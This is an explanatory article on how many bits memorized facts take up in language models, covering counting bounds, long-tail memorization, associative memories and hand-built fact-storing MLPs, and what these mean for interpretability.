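# Memorized facts in language models: how many bits they take and whether an explanation can leave them out

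## Facts, bits and parameters

Memorized facts in a language model are pieces of information, such as the capital of France or a novelist's birthday, that the model retains from its training text and can reproduce when asked. Researchers have spent several years measuring how much space these facts take up. A second question is whether an explanation of how a model works has to account for every fact in it, or can describe the model's mechanisms and leave out the facts themselves. Both questions rest on a few ideas from computing and information theory.

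### How a language model comes to hold facts

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. For example, after "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. To generate text, a program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

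The model calculates the probabilities from its input using numbers called parameters, often loosely called weights. The parameters start out random. Training runs the model over a large body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

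The facts in the training text are not labelled, but training a model to predict text still favours learning them. Two of Jurafsky and Martin's examples are "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Completing the first takes some mathematics and completing the second takes the name Virginia Woolf, and the same procedure pushes the parameters towards both answers. How the parameters come to store a name is much less clear. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) write in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that when a model is asked for the capital of France, "Paris" emerges "from a tangle of weights".

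A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits (binary digits, each 0 or 1), called its precision. A parameter has about four billion possible values at 32 bits, 65,536 at 16 bits, 256 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Engineers commonly train at 32 or 16 bits and then round the parameters to 8 or 4, which is called quantization, because the smaller model takes fewer computing resources to run. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of an 8-billion-parameter model as around 32 gigabytes at 32 bits. At 4 bits it would be about 4 gigabytes. The paper's model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for every parameter, so it has no room to store all that text word for word.

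A parameter's precision limits how much information it can store. A parameter with 256 possible settings can store at most 8 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) call a trivial upper bound in *Physics of Language Models*. In controlled experiments, models store only about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, depending on what the experimenters have them store and how the bits are counted.

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position in the text and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which reads the lists and adds to their values. Attention layers move information between positions, so in "The capital of France is", the position of "is" can use information computed at "France". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, often called feedforward layers, process each position separately. They multiply its list by one grid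 of weights, apply a simple nonlinear function, and multiply the result by another grid.

Transformers can store facts without MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers that had none, and with enough repetition of each fact, these models stored nearly as much per parameter as ordinary ones. In large models that do have MLP layers, Dugan and colleagues note, researchers tracing factual answers have found that these layers play a crucial part in recall. It has become common to talk as if the facts are stored there.

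### Counting the bits in a fact

In this literature, a fact usually means a triple of subject, attribute and value, such as (France, capital, Paris). Much human knowledge does not fit this form, including the causes of a war or the ability to tell a good argument from a bad one. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that their domain is restricted, but they chose it because its contents can be counted exactly.

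Here "bit" has a slightly different sense from before: it is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four such options takes two bits, a choice among eight takes three, and a choice among *n* takes log₂ *n*. A birthday is one of 365 days, so it takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A thousand unrelated birthdays therefore take about 8,500 bits, or just over one kilobyte.

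The number of bits depends on which attributes are stored as well as on how many facts there are. A passport number takes far more bits than a gender because it has many more possible values. For their experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li invented people by drawing attributes at random from lists. The birth date came from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which makes 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. The employer came from a list of 263, or about 8 bits. The city where the person works adds no bits because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so anyone who knows the employer can find it in a list of headquarters.

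So the figure of 8,500 bits depends on the thousand people being unrelated. If they were 500 pairs of twins, listed side by side, the figure would be half as large.

Outcomes are seldom equally likely in practice, and one with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to encode. Language models assign probabilities, so this rule applies to them. If a model gives every day of the year the same probability, encoding a birthday takes the full 8.5 bits. Once training has raised the probability of the right date to one half, it takes one bit, and when the right date is nearly certain, it takes almost none. The drop from 8.5 bits measures what the model has stored about that birthday. Morris and colleagues base their method on this drop. They consider a piece of data memorized to the extent that someone who has the model can write the data down in fewer bits.

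Research on memorized facts often uses birthdays as an example because nothing predicts them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats them as the standard case of an arbitrary fact, one with no learnable pattern behind it. Spelling does have a pattern, so a model that has seen enough correctly spelled text makes few spelling mistakes even in new sentences. A person's name doesn't help a model work out their birthday. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model that hasn't memorized a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it.

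### The phone book and the sum

An old-fashioned phone book pairs each name with a number, and no rule leads from the one to the other. It is a lookup table: a list that pairs each input with its output and has no structure beyond the pairing. Suppose it covers a million people and that the phone company handed out ten-digit numbers at random. Each number then carries about 33 bits and the book about 33 million, or some 4 megabytes, and a counting argument shows that no cleverer encoding can reliably do better. (Real books compress a little, because neighbours share area codes.)

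Addition could also be stored in a table, with a row for the sum of every pair of whole numbers of up to ten digits. That table would have 10²⁰ rows. Nobody writes it out because the method children learn at school gives every sum, which is to line up the digits, add each column, and carry when a column's total passes nine.

Transformers can store that method in very few parameters. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two such numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 held-out pairs. By April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters, and the smallest entry with weights set by hand had 10. Both got every test pair right. In these networks, attention lines up the matching digits and the MLP layer does the arithmetic for each pair of digits. The model handles the carry by writing its answer one digit at a time and reading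 back what it has written.

Even at 64 bits each, the adder's 62 parameters take 3,968 bits, fewer than 470 birthdays need. This count somewhat understates the adder's size, because the contest's rules exclude some fixed components and part of the method is in the network's layout, which a full description would have to include. But any reasonable allowance for the layout would still be far smaller than a table with 10²⁰ rows.

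The phone book and the sum differ in description length, the number of bits in the shortest full description of a thing, given what the reader already has. Kolmogorov complexity is the formal version. An example from Morris and colleagues shows why the reader matters. The number 1267650600228229401496703205376 has 31 digits and takes about 103 bits to spell out digit by digit. It also equals 2 to the power 100, which is a much shorter full description for a reader who can do arithmetic. No general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary string, so researchers estimate its length with the best compression they can get, which can overestimate the length but never underestimate it.

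A model memorizes when it stores information about particular training examples that does not help with new ones, and generalizes when it learns regularities that do. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team illustrates memorization with the example that knowing LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

A correct answer is poor evidence that a model memorized it, because the model may have worked it out. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can return the right sum for a pair of numbers that never appeared in its training text. Memorizing a fact is also different from memorizing a sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li count a birthday as stored only if the model can use it, for instance to answer "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", and not if it can only recite the biography that mentioned it.

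Much of what a model learns is part rule and part memorization. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" works most of the time and words like "child" have to be learned one by one. The shortest description of such material is a rule plus a list of exceptions. Facts about people can be like this too. The team picked the sports of professional athletes as a nearly pure case of memorization, yet a surname can be a clue to where a family comes from, which may slightly shift the odds between baseball and basketball. Such a clue saves a fraction of a bit for some athletes, but the model still has to memorize each athlete's sport.

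### What there is to explain

Training gives developers a network that works, but no explanation of what its billions of weights do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to provide one by working out the computations in the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field is guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand, but that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of such a description.

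The usual goal, as the Google DeepMind team describes it, is to break a network's calculation into a circuit, which is a graph of simple operations. Each operation is about as simple as a built-in function in a programming language, and its inputs and outputs are features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this word is a surname" or "this column needs a carry". The adding networks suit this approach well. Someone who has found the part that lines up the digits, the part that adds them and the route by which the carry moves has explained the network, and can predict its output for two numbers nobody has tried.

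The most ambitious goal in interpretability is to understand everything in a model. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the aim is to "fully understand how neural networks work", though he grants that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, which still seemed far out of reach, in favour of narrower and more practical work.

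The ambitious aim is difficult, and stored facts may be a separate obstacle that better tools would not obviously remove. Suppose a researcher shows that a block of weights works as a phone book, and works out how a name reaches the block and how a number leaves it. The researcher still cannot say which number belongs to which name without reading out the entries. The Google DeepMind team argues that for a pure lookup, writing out the table is the only interpretation there is. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected along similar lines that reality is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of the detail, and that no human can hold all of it.

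If part of a model works like a phone book, an explanation of that part must be at least as long as the book if it includes the entries. An explanation that covers only how the model looks up entries can be short, but it can't be used to predict any of the numbers.

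## The counting argument for a minimum size

A network that reproduces a list of unrelated facts takes up at least as many bits as the list. The proof only counts possibilities, so it applies to every kind of network and every training method.

Suppose three people were each born in one of four cities. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible tables of their birthplaces. Someone designs a network before knowing which table is true, then adjusts its weights to fit that table. If the weights have fewer than 64 possible settings, at least two tables must share a setting. The network then gives the same answers for both tables, so it gets at least one birthplace wrong for one of them. Fitting every possible table takes at least 64 settings, which is 6 bits, or 2 bits per person.

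In general, N facts with T equally likely values each can form Tᴺ tables, and every table needs a weight setting of its own. If S is the number of settings, then S ≥ Tᴺ, and therefore

log₂ S ≥ N log₂ T.

A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2 to the power bP settings, so to store any N facts with T possible values each, bP must be at least N log₂ T. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound, adding up the bits for attributes that have different numbers of values. The invented people in its experiments have a birthplace (7 possibilities), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which come to about 31 bits per person. A thousand such people need about 31,000 bits, so a network with 8-bit parameters needs at least about 3,900 of them to recall everyone.

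That number is a minimum, and a trained network may need many more parameters. The proof is only about whether some weight setting gives the right answers, not whether training would find it. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained stored about 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of what 8-bit parameters allow in principle.

### When recall is imperfect

A trained model may assign some facts a probability of 1 and others a probability between that of a blind guess and 1. Allen-Zhu and Li extend the argument to this case with a lemma about probability. A network with only one possible setting of its weights gives the same answers whatever the true table is, so its chance of reproducing the true table, averaged over the 64 possible tables, is at most 1 in 64. With two settings the chance is at most 2 in 64, and each further bit in the weights can at most double it. A network that reproduces the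 table with average probability *p* therefore has at least 64*p* settings.

The loss that developers track in training, when measured in bits, is the log₂(1/*p*) bits still needed to encode a fact whose right value the model gives probability *p*. With the loss averaged over all the facts, the bound becomes

log₂ S ≥ N (log₂ T − loss).

The full result, Theorem 3.2 of their paper, covers a model that also has to learn who is in the table and which values are possible. An experimenter draws N names at random from a pool of N₀. Each person has K attributes, and each attribute has its own list of D strings, such as the names of employers. Each string is L tokens long, with tokens from a vocabulary of V. A value consists of C strings from the list; a birth date could have one for the month, one for the day and one for the year. The minimum size is the sum of three parts, minus a correction that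 is negligible for large tables.

| Part | Minimum number of bits | With perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| Names | N (log₂(N₀ − N) − loss on names) | N log₂((N₀ − N)/N) |
| Values | NK (C log₂ D − loss on values) | NKC log₂ D |
| Value vocabulary | KD (log₂((Vᴸ − D)/D) − loss on the first string) | KD log₂((Vᴸ − D)/D) |

The loss on names can't fall to zero. When a model that has learned all N names has to produce one, it can do no better than to give each a probability of 1/N, which leaves a loss of log₂ N bits. This loss remains because the names have no order. The model has to store which names are in the table, but it saves the bits that a numbered list would use for their positions.

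The values part applies the simple argument to every attribute of every person. The value vocabulary is the number of bits needed to learn the strings themselves, counted once however many people share an employer. It is usually small, but it can make up most of the total. For example, suppose 100,000 people each have one attribute whose value is one of 10,000 strings, and each string is 50 random tokens from a vocabulary of 40,000. Specifying everyone's string takes about 1.3 million bits, while the list of strings takes about 7.5 million.

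To prove the theorem, Allen-Zhu and Li recover the table from the model, first the names, then the vocabulary, then the values, and base each guess on everything already recovered. They recover the vocabulary by asking the model about people picked at random, so the theorem requires enough people for every string to turn up many times. With perfect recall, the bound matches the length of a direct encoding of the table up to lower-order terms, so no bound of this kind can improve on it by more than those terms.

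### Ten million invented people

Each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's main dataset of invented biographies has a birth date, an employer, a gender, a birth city (from 200), a university (from 300) and a major (from 100), all drawn independently. These six attributes total 47.6 bits. The names come from a pool of 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million.

With ten million people, one name in 16 is in use, which adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits per person. The total is 51.6 bits each, or 516 million bits for everybody, about 65 megabytes. (The 4 bits are an approximation that works best when the pool is much larger than the table. An exact count of the possible sets of names gives 5.4 bits per person and raises the total to about 66 megabytes.)

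A biography in this format is about 330 characters long, so the full text for ten million people takes about 3.3 gigabytes, fifty times the minimum. The excess is sentence structure, spelling and repeated names like "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", all of which a model can learn once. The calculation leaves out the list of possible values, but its 863 names of cities, universities, majors and employers would add only about 20 kilobytes.

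Storing the 516 million bits would take about 65 million parameters if each held 8 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that trained models reach, it would take about 260 million.

### One fixed table

Theorem 3.2 has to be about the average over random draws of the table. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that if a single table were known in advance, a designer could write the answers into the architecture, and the network would need no trainable parameters. This seems like a serious gap, because the real world has only one table of capitals and one table of birthdays.

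A count of the weights alone misses any facts stored in the network's architecture. An argument based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, closes most of this gap because it counts the whole network, including its layout, its weights and the code that runs it. Given all of that, a short program can ask the network about each person in turn and print the answers. The network's full description, this program and the list of people together describe the table, so their combined length can't be less than the table's shortest description, even if some facts move from the weights into the architecture.

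A counting argument also shows that most tables have no short description. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that there are fewer than 2ᵐ binary strings shorter than *m* bits, so fewer than 2ᵐ objects can have descriptions that short. Therefore, fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of a given length can be shortened by more than *k* bits. The attributes of the ten million people make a string of 476 million bits. If they are drawn at random, the probability that this string can be shortened by more than 100 bits is less than 1 in 10³⁰.

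On average, the two ways of counting agree when the process that generates the table is simple, but they disagree in the hard-coding case. The earlier paper *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a process that can produce only one string. This process has zero entropy, so a count based on random draws gives zero bits, even though the string may have no short description.

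The argument has two qualifications. First, the choice of programming language changes the program's length by a constant, which would be as large as the table in a language that had the birthdays built in as a command. Second, nobody can prove that real facts don't follow a short rule. The digits of π look random, but a short program generates them. It is safe to assume, though not proven, that no such program generates real birthdays.

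### Why training favours rare facts

The bound gives the minimum number of bits needed to store a fact. A developer could try to save those bits by training a model to learn general patterns and skip rare facts, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows that this lowers accuracy whenever rare cases together make up a large share of the data.

His setting is classification, where an algorithm learns from examples to label items. In many datasets a few kinds of item are common and a very large number are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Some kinds will appear exactly once in the training data. If nothing else in the data helps to predict the label of such an item, the algorithm can only get it right by memorizing it. This is a waste for true outliers, which will never come up again, but other items are merely uncommon and will come up again about as often as they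 did in training. A single appearance isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the best policy is to memorize them all.

By Feldman's theorem, each training item that the algorithm still gets wrong raises its error by the item's expected future frequency. He calculates the increase for 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of item, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. An item seen once will appear on average about 0.47 times in the next 50,000 examples. With ten equally common labels, an algorithm that doesn't fit the examples seen only once has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible algorithm, which errs about 15% of the time.

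There are about 8,500 of those once-seen items, and each label, chosen from ten, takes 3.3 bits. Together the labels take about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes, and storing them accounts for the whole 7 points.

Feldman counts an example as memorized if removing it from the training set greatly lowers the probability that the model gets it right, say by more than 0.5. In later work with Chiyuan Zhang, he found that removing memorized examples from standard image datasets significantly lowered accuracy on new images. He also cites models trained with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single example can affect the result. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, one such model reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same model trained without the limit. This gap fits the theory, though privacy training may also lower accuracy for other reasons.

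*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that Feldman's test measures generalization, because it checks whether the other examples are enough to predict a given one. The paper instead measures memorization by how accurately a network can predict randomly assigned labels, and on a standard image dataset this accuracy was uncorrelated with Feldman's scores. The objection is reasonable for pictures of birds, but it matters less for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where the other examples don't help at all. A model that gives a birthday correctly only when it was in the training data has stored it.

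Feldman's theorem is about labels, which take few bits. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended the idea to whole examples and measured memorization in bits. They constructed prediction problems, including a simplified version of predicting the next symbol in a text, in which any sufficiently accurate model has to encode a fixed fraction of all the bits in its training data. Most of those bits are irrelevant to the task, but a learner that has seen only one example of a kind can't tell which details are relevant. As with Theorem 3.2, the proof needs the problem to be drawn at random, because a learner that knew the problem in advance could ignore the data. They also assume that different kinds of example are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. A 2025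 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, considers it unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

Learners need to memorize less when they have more data. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) study the problem of telling whether a point belongs to a given cluster. With one example of the cluster, an accurate learner has to retain a number of bits proportional to the length of the example. With *n* examples, the minimum falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, and in one variant of the problem much faster. This does not by itself show that a model trained on enough text would have no need to memorize.

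But this result counts only excess information, meaning details of the training examples that don't help the learner infer the process behind them. A birthday that appears in a hundred documents is part of what the process produces, so it isn't excess. Having a hundred documents lets a model forget how each one was worded, but storing the birthday still takes 8.5 bits.

### Correlated facts and a reader with an encyclopedia

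All these calculations depend heavily on the assumption that facts are unrelated, but real facts often are related. Houliston and colleagues give the example that a Japanese person is more likely than a Kenyan to be over 60. If there are 200 equally likely countries of birth, storing one person's country takes 7.6 bits. If a surname lets a reader guess the country correctly 90% of the time, and the other countries share the remaining 10% equally, storing it takes about 1.2 bits. The rule linking surnames to countries must also be stored, but only once.

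Houliston and colleagues tested this on small transformers. In their synthetic data, each of a person's attributes either followed from the family name or was random, and they varied the share that followed from the name. As that share rose, smaller networks were enough to reach 95% recall. The correct bound for related facts replaces log₂ T with the entropy of the facts, the average number of bits each fact needs after accounting for every regularity. The minimum size still grows in proportion to the number of facts, but at a lower rate that depends on how predictable real facts are, which has to be measured.

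An explanation can also be shorter if the reader already has the facts. Suppose the reader wants to know what a model will answer to every question about the ten million people, and has an encyclopedia with all the correct answers. With six attributes per person, the encyclopedia has 60 million entries. The explanation then needs to list only the entries the model gets wrong and what it answers for each.

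Information theory gives the cost of marking the wrong entries. If a fraction *q* are wrong, and the errors fall at random, the marks take H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits per entry. Each wrong answer, if it is random too, takes about as many bits as a right one, on average 7.9. Without the encyclopedia, the reader needs the full 476 million bits, about 60 megabytes. With it, the cost depends on how good the model is:

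| Entries the model gets right | Marking the errors | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.8 million bits | 4.8 million bits | 1.2 MB |
| 90% | 28 million bits | 48 million bits | 9.5 MB |
| 50% | 60 million bits | 238 million bits | 37 MB |

The saving is about fifty-fold for a model that is right 99% of the time, but modest for one that is right half the time, because the encyclopedia doesn't help predict mistakes. A reader who only needs to know which entries the model gets right, and not what it answers elsewhere, could skip the wrong answers and would need 7.5 megabytes in the 50% case. Real errors also have patterns, so if a model errs mostly on obscure people, a reader who knows which people are obscure needs fewer bits to mark the errors.

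The formal name for this quantity is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as extra input. The facts still take 476 million bits, but those bits are now stored in the reader's encyclopedia. The saving depends on having the right encyclopedia, and for anything that no reference work covers, the reader still needs the full number of bits.

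The network itself can also look facts up instead of storing them. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions about any number of people if it can query an external database. It has to recognize the attribute in the question, copy the name into a query and copy out the result. The network's size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people.

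The counting argument doesn't determine how a network arranges the facts it holds. It requires a separate weight setting for each table but doesn't restrict which setting goes with which table. One network could store each person's details in a separate block of weights, where anyone who knew the layout could read them. Another could store the same data encrypted with a short key, so that nothing can be learned from any one block alone. Both take about 65 megabytes for the ten million people.

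## Networks constructed by hand to hold facts

The counting argument gives the minimum number of bits needed to hold a list of facts, but it doesn't produce a network that holds them. Several research groups have calculated a network's weights directly from a list of facts to see how close to that minimum a network can come. They also know exactly how the network stores its facts, because they designed it.

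### Memories made of outer products

The oldest designs are associative memories, which store pairs of patterns and return the second pattern of a pair when given the first. The simplest kind is a single grid of weights, or matrix. Each pattern is a list of numbers, or vector. To store a pair, the designer multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a grid called the outer product, and adds that grid to the matrix. With keys k and values v, the matrix is

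W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

To look up a key, the designer multiplies W by it and compares the output with every value on a list. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the value with the highest score is the answer. Here are three facts in two dimensions:

| Country | Key | Capital | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | Paris | (0, 1) |
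| Japan | (0, 1) | Tokyo | (1, 0) |
| Kenya | (−0.6, −0.8) | Nairobi | (−0.8, −0.6) |

The three outer products add up to a matrix with rows (0.48, 1.64) and (1.36, 0.48). Multiplying it by the key for France gives (0.48, 1.36), which scores 1.36 for Paris, 0.48 for Tokyo and −1.2 for Nairobi. The matrix also gives the right capitals for Japan and Kenya. The output for France isn't exactly the value for Paris, because the keys for France and Kenya are not at right angles, so the output also includes a multiple of the value for Nairobi. This effect is called cross-talk. The lookup still works because Paris only has to score higher than the other capitals.

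Adding Peru, with key (0.8, −0.6), and Lima, with value (0.6, −0.8), changes the matrix's rows to (0.96, 1.28) and (0.72, 0.96). France now scores 0.96 for Tokyo and 0.72 for Paris, and Peru scores zero for every capital. No 2 × 2 matrix gets all four facts right, because a matrix can stretch, turn or flip the plane but can't otherwise change the order of directions around a circle, as this table requires.

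Three classical results give the capacity of larger memories. In 1969 David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins described a memory with *n* input lines and *n* output lines, whose weights are on-off switches joining each input line to each output line. Storing a pair of patterns turns on every switch that joins an active input line to an active output line. The memory works best when each pattern has about log₂ *n* active lines and half the switches are on. An output line that should stay silent then fires only if all log₂ *n* switches joining it to active input lines are on. This has a probability of 1 in *n*, so each lookup produces about one stray line. For large *n* and random patterns, the memory holds up to ln 2, or 0.69, bits per switch.

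John Hopfield's 1982 network has N two-state units, all connected to one another, with weights set by the outer-product rule. It recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Hopfield found that it could hold about 0.15N random patterns before errors became severe. In 1987, Robert McEliece and colleagues showed that the limit for large N is about N/(2 ln N) if most patterns must be recovered without error. For 1,000 units, these limits are about 150 and 72 patterns.

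In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many patterns a single unit with N inputs can classify correctly with the best possible weights, however those weights are found. For random patterns with equally likely yes and no answers, the limit is 2N when N is large, or 2 bits per weight. The limit is lower if each answer must be correct by a margin. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter in trained transformers, but the match is probably a coincidence, because Gardner studied a single unit whose weights have unlimited precision.

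### Storage nearly in proportion to parameters

A Hopfield network with a *d* × *d* weight matrix stores at most about *d* patterns, because it has to reproduce each one in full. A language model only has to rank the right token first. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2025) proves that under this looser requirement, the outer-product rule used in Hopfield networks stores a number of pairs proportional to the number of weights, *d*², up to logarithmic factors.

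The proof requires keys and values that point in random directions, and no two keys may share a value. If several keys share one, the capacity of the matrix can fall to about *d*. The capacity is also about *d* if the keys are all at right angles to one another. Letting the keys overlap slightly raises the capacity because it allows far more keys than there are dimensions, an arrangement interpretability researchers call superposition.

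For an MLP layer, the proof uses the nonlinear step between the two matrices to suppress cross-talk. The first matrix is essentially random, and the second is a sum of outer products. Together they approximate a memory in which each overlap between keys is raised to a power. An overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001 when cubed, while a key's overlap with itself stays at 1. The number of facts the layer can store is nearly proportional to its width times *d*, and therefore to its number of parameters. When Nichani and colleagues trained matrices and MLPs to store as many pairs as possible at 99% accuracy, capacity grew in the same way.

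They then put the memory inside a one-layer transformer. Its input is a string of random tokens that contains a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as capital, at random positions. The model has to find both and give the answer. It can do this in either of two ways:

- Attention copies the subject and the relation to the last position, and the MLP maps the pair to the answer.
- Attention does everything. One part adds up all the answers that go with France, and another adds up all the capitals. Paris is in both sums, so it scores 2 where the others score at most 1.

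The attention-only version helps explain how Allen-Zhu and Li's transformers without MLP layers could store facts. It works only if different relations have different answers and the vectors have at least about as many dimensions as any one relation has possible answers.

Nichani and colleagues also analysed how a simplified attention-only model learns this task. Before it learns the individual facts, it goes through a stage they call hallucination, in which it answers from the relation alone. For example, it would offer the same range of capitals for any country.

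These memories are efficient but harder to read. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses a much plainer design for a frozen MLP that must always answer correctly. The MLP has three neurons for every combination of a subject and an answer, whether or not the combination is true, so 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers require 3 million neurons. It can also find the relation from the subject and answer, or the subject from the relation and answer.

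For the MLP, "nearly in proportion" is a loose description, because the proven guarantee falls short of the counting bound by a factor of up to the eleventh power of the logarithm of the number of facts. For a million facts, the natural logarithm is 13.8, and its eleventh power is more than three trillion. The construction does far better in practice, but we can conclude little from the guarantee alone about networks of realistic size.

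### Encoding the keys and decoding the values

Later constructions removed most of this gap. Suppose an MLP must return one of T values, each a vector of 1,000 numbers. Producing the vector exactly would take about 1,000 parameters per fact. But picking one of T values takes only log₂ T bits, about 20 if T is a million. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) therefore have the MLP produce a short code, whose length is proportional to log T, and expand it afterwards.

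The researchers design the expansion, or decoder, first, as a matrix of random numbers. To get the code for a value, they multiply the best output direction for that value by the transpose of this matrix. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections roughly preserve dot products, so the right value still scores highest if the code is long enough. Tightly clustered values need longer codes. The researchers defined a measure of how separable the values are, called decodability, which very closely predicted the MLP size needed for a given number of facts in both constructed and trained MLPs.

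The encoder has to turn each key into its value's code. The encoder is simplest when each key stands for a pair of different positions (i, j) and is written as a vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. One half of the encoder, called the gate, lets only position i through. The other half is a matrix that stores the number to be returned for (i, j), with its sign reversed, in row i and column j. Multiplying the two halves gives the right number for each key. In this case the weights are a readable lookup table, and the number of bits in the complete construction matches the counting bound up to a constant factor.

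For keys in general position, the gates are random. Requiring every key to produce the right number then gives a set of linear equations in the remaining weights, one for each fact. The equations have a solution as long as there are at least as many of these weights as facts. A computer solves the system once for each number in the code. Each weight in the solution generally depends on many facts, so the table is no longer visible in the weights, although the network still answers every question correctly.

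For N facts with N possible values, the constructed network uses a number of parameters proportional to N log N. The minimum number of parameters needed grows at the same rate if each parameter has a fixed number of bits.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reach the same scaling without solving equations. Their simplest MLP multiplies the key by two random matrices and multiplies the two results entry by entry, which gives *m* numbers called the key's features. The output matrix is the sum of the outer products of each value with its key's features, and a memory built from outer products is called Hebbian. This construction squares the overlaps between keys.

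How large this MLP has to be follows from its margin, the amount by which the right value outscores its closest rival. In the example with three capitals, the margin for France is 1.36 − 0.48 = 0.88. For keys and values in random directions, the smallest margin over all the facts is at least about

1 − C √(N log N / (m*d*)),

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the right fact, and the square root is the worst cross-talk from all the others. The margin stays above zero if m*d*, which is proportional to the number of parameters, is larger than a constant times N log N.

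This calculation treats parameters as exact real numbers. The construction matches the minimum number of parameters, but with limited precision its total number of bits exceeds the minimum by a logarithmic factor. It also needs more storage when keys and values cluster, as they do in real language models.

An MLP needs a larger margin inside a transformer than on its own, because attention mixes traces of the surrounding tokens into the key. Garcia and colleagues put a trained fact-storing MLP into a one-layer transformer and widened the MLP step by step. On its own, the MLP got every fact right as soon as the smallest margin was positive, but the whole transformer became accurate only when that margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues found that the more facts they packed into an MLP of a given size, the harder it was for a transformer to use.

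Both groups compared their MLPs with MLPs trained on the same facts by gradient descent, the usual training method, and with the MLP of Nichani and colleagues. They call the latter the NTK construction because it uses a mathematical tool called the neural tangent kernel.

| Constructed MLP | Where it was tested | Parameters against a trained MLP | Parameters against the NTK construction |
|---|---|---|---|
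| Dugan and colleagues, weights from formulas | on its own | about 20 times more | 5 to 150 times fewer |
| Garcia and colleagues, weights fitted by least squares | on its own | 6 to 10 times more | 10 to 104 times fewer |
| Garcia and colleagues, weights fitted by least squares | inside a one-layer transformer | at most 3 times more | 15 to 63 times fewer |

Part of the improvement in the last row may come from the transformer's need for spare margin, which makes trained MLPs larger too. When Dugan and colleagues kept their encoder and decoder but trained both by gradient descent, the gap to an ordinary trained MLP shrank from about 20 times to about 4 times. So some of the inefficiency comes from the formulas for the weights and some from the design.

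### What a complete description contains

The instructions for building these networks take a few lines of pseudocode. The random matrices can come from a random number generator, so one starting number (the seed) is enough to reproduce them. If the keys and values are also random vectors, the only other thing the description needs is the list of facts. For a million facts with a million possible values each, that list takes about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes.

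Anyone with the instructions, the seed and the list of facts can rebuild every weight exactly. The list isn't needed to work out how large the network must be or how much noise it will tolerate. The method for building such a network has a short description, but the facts it stores do not.

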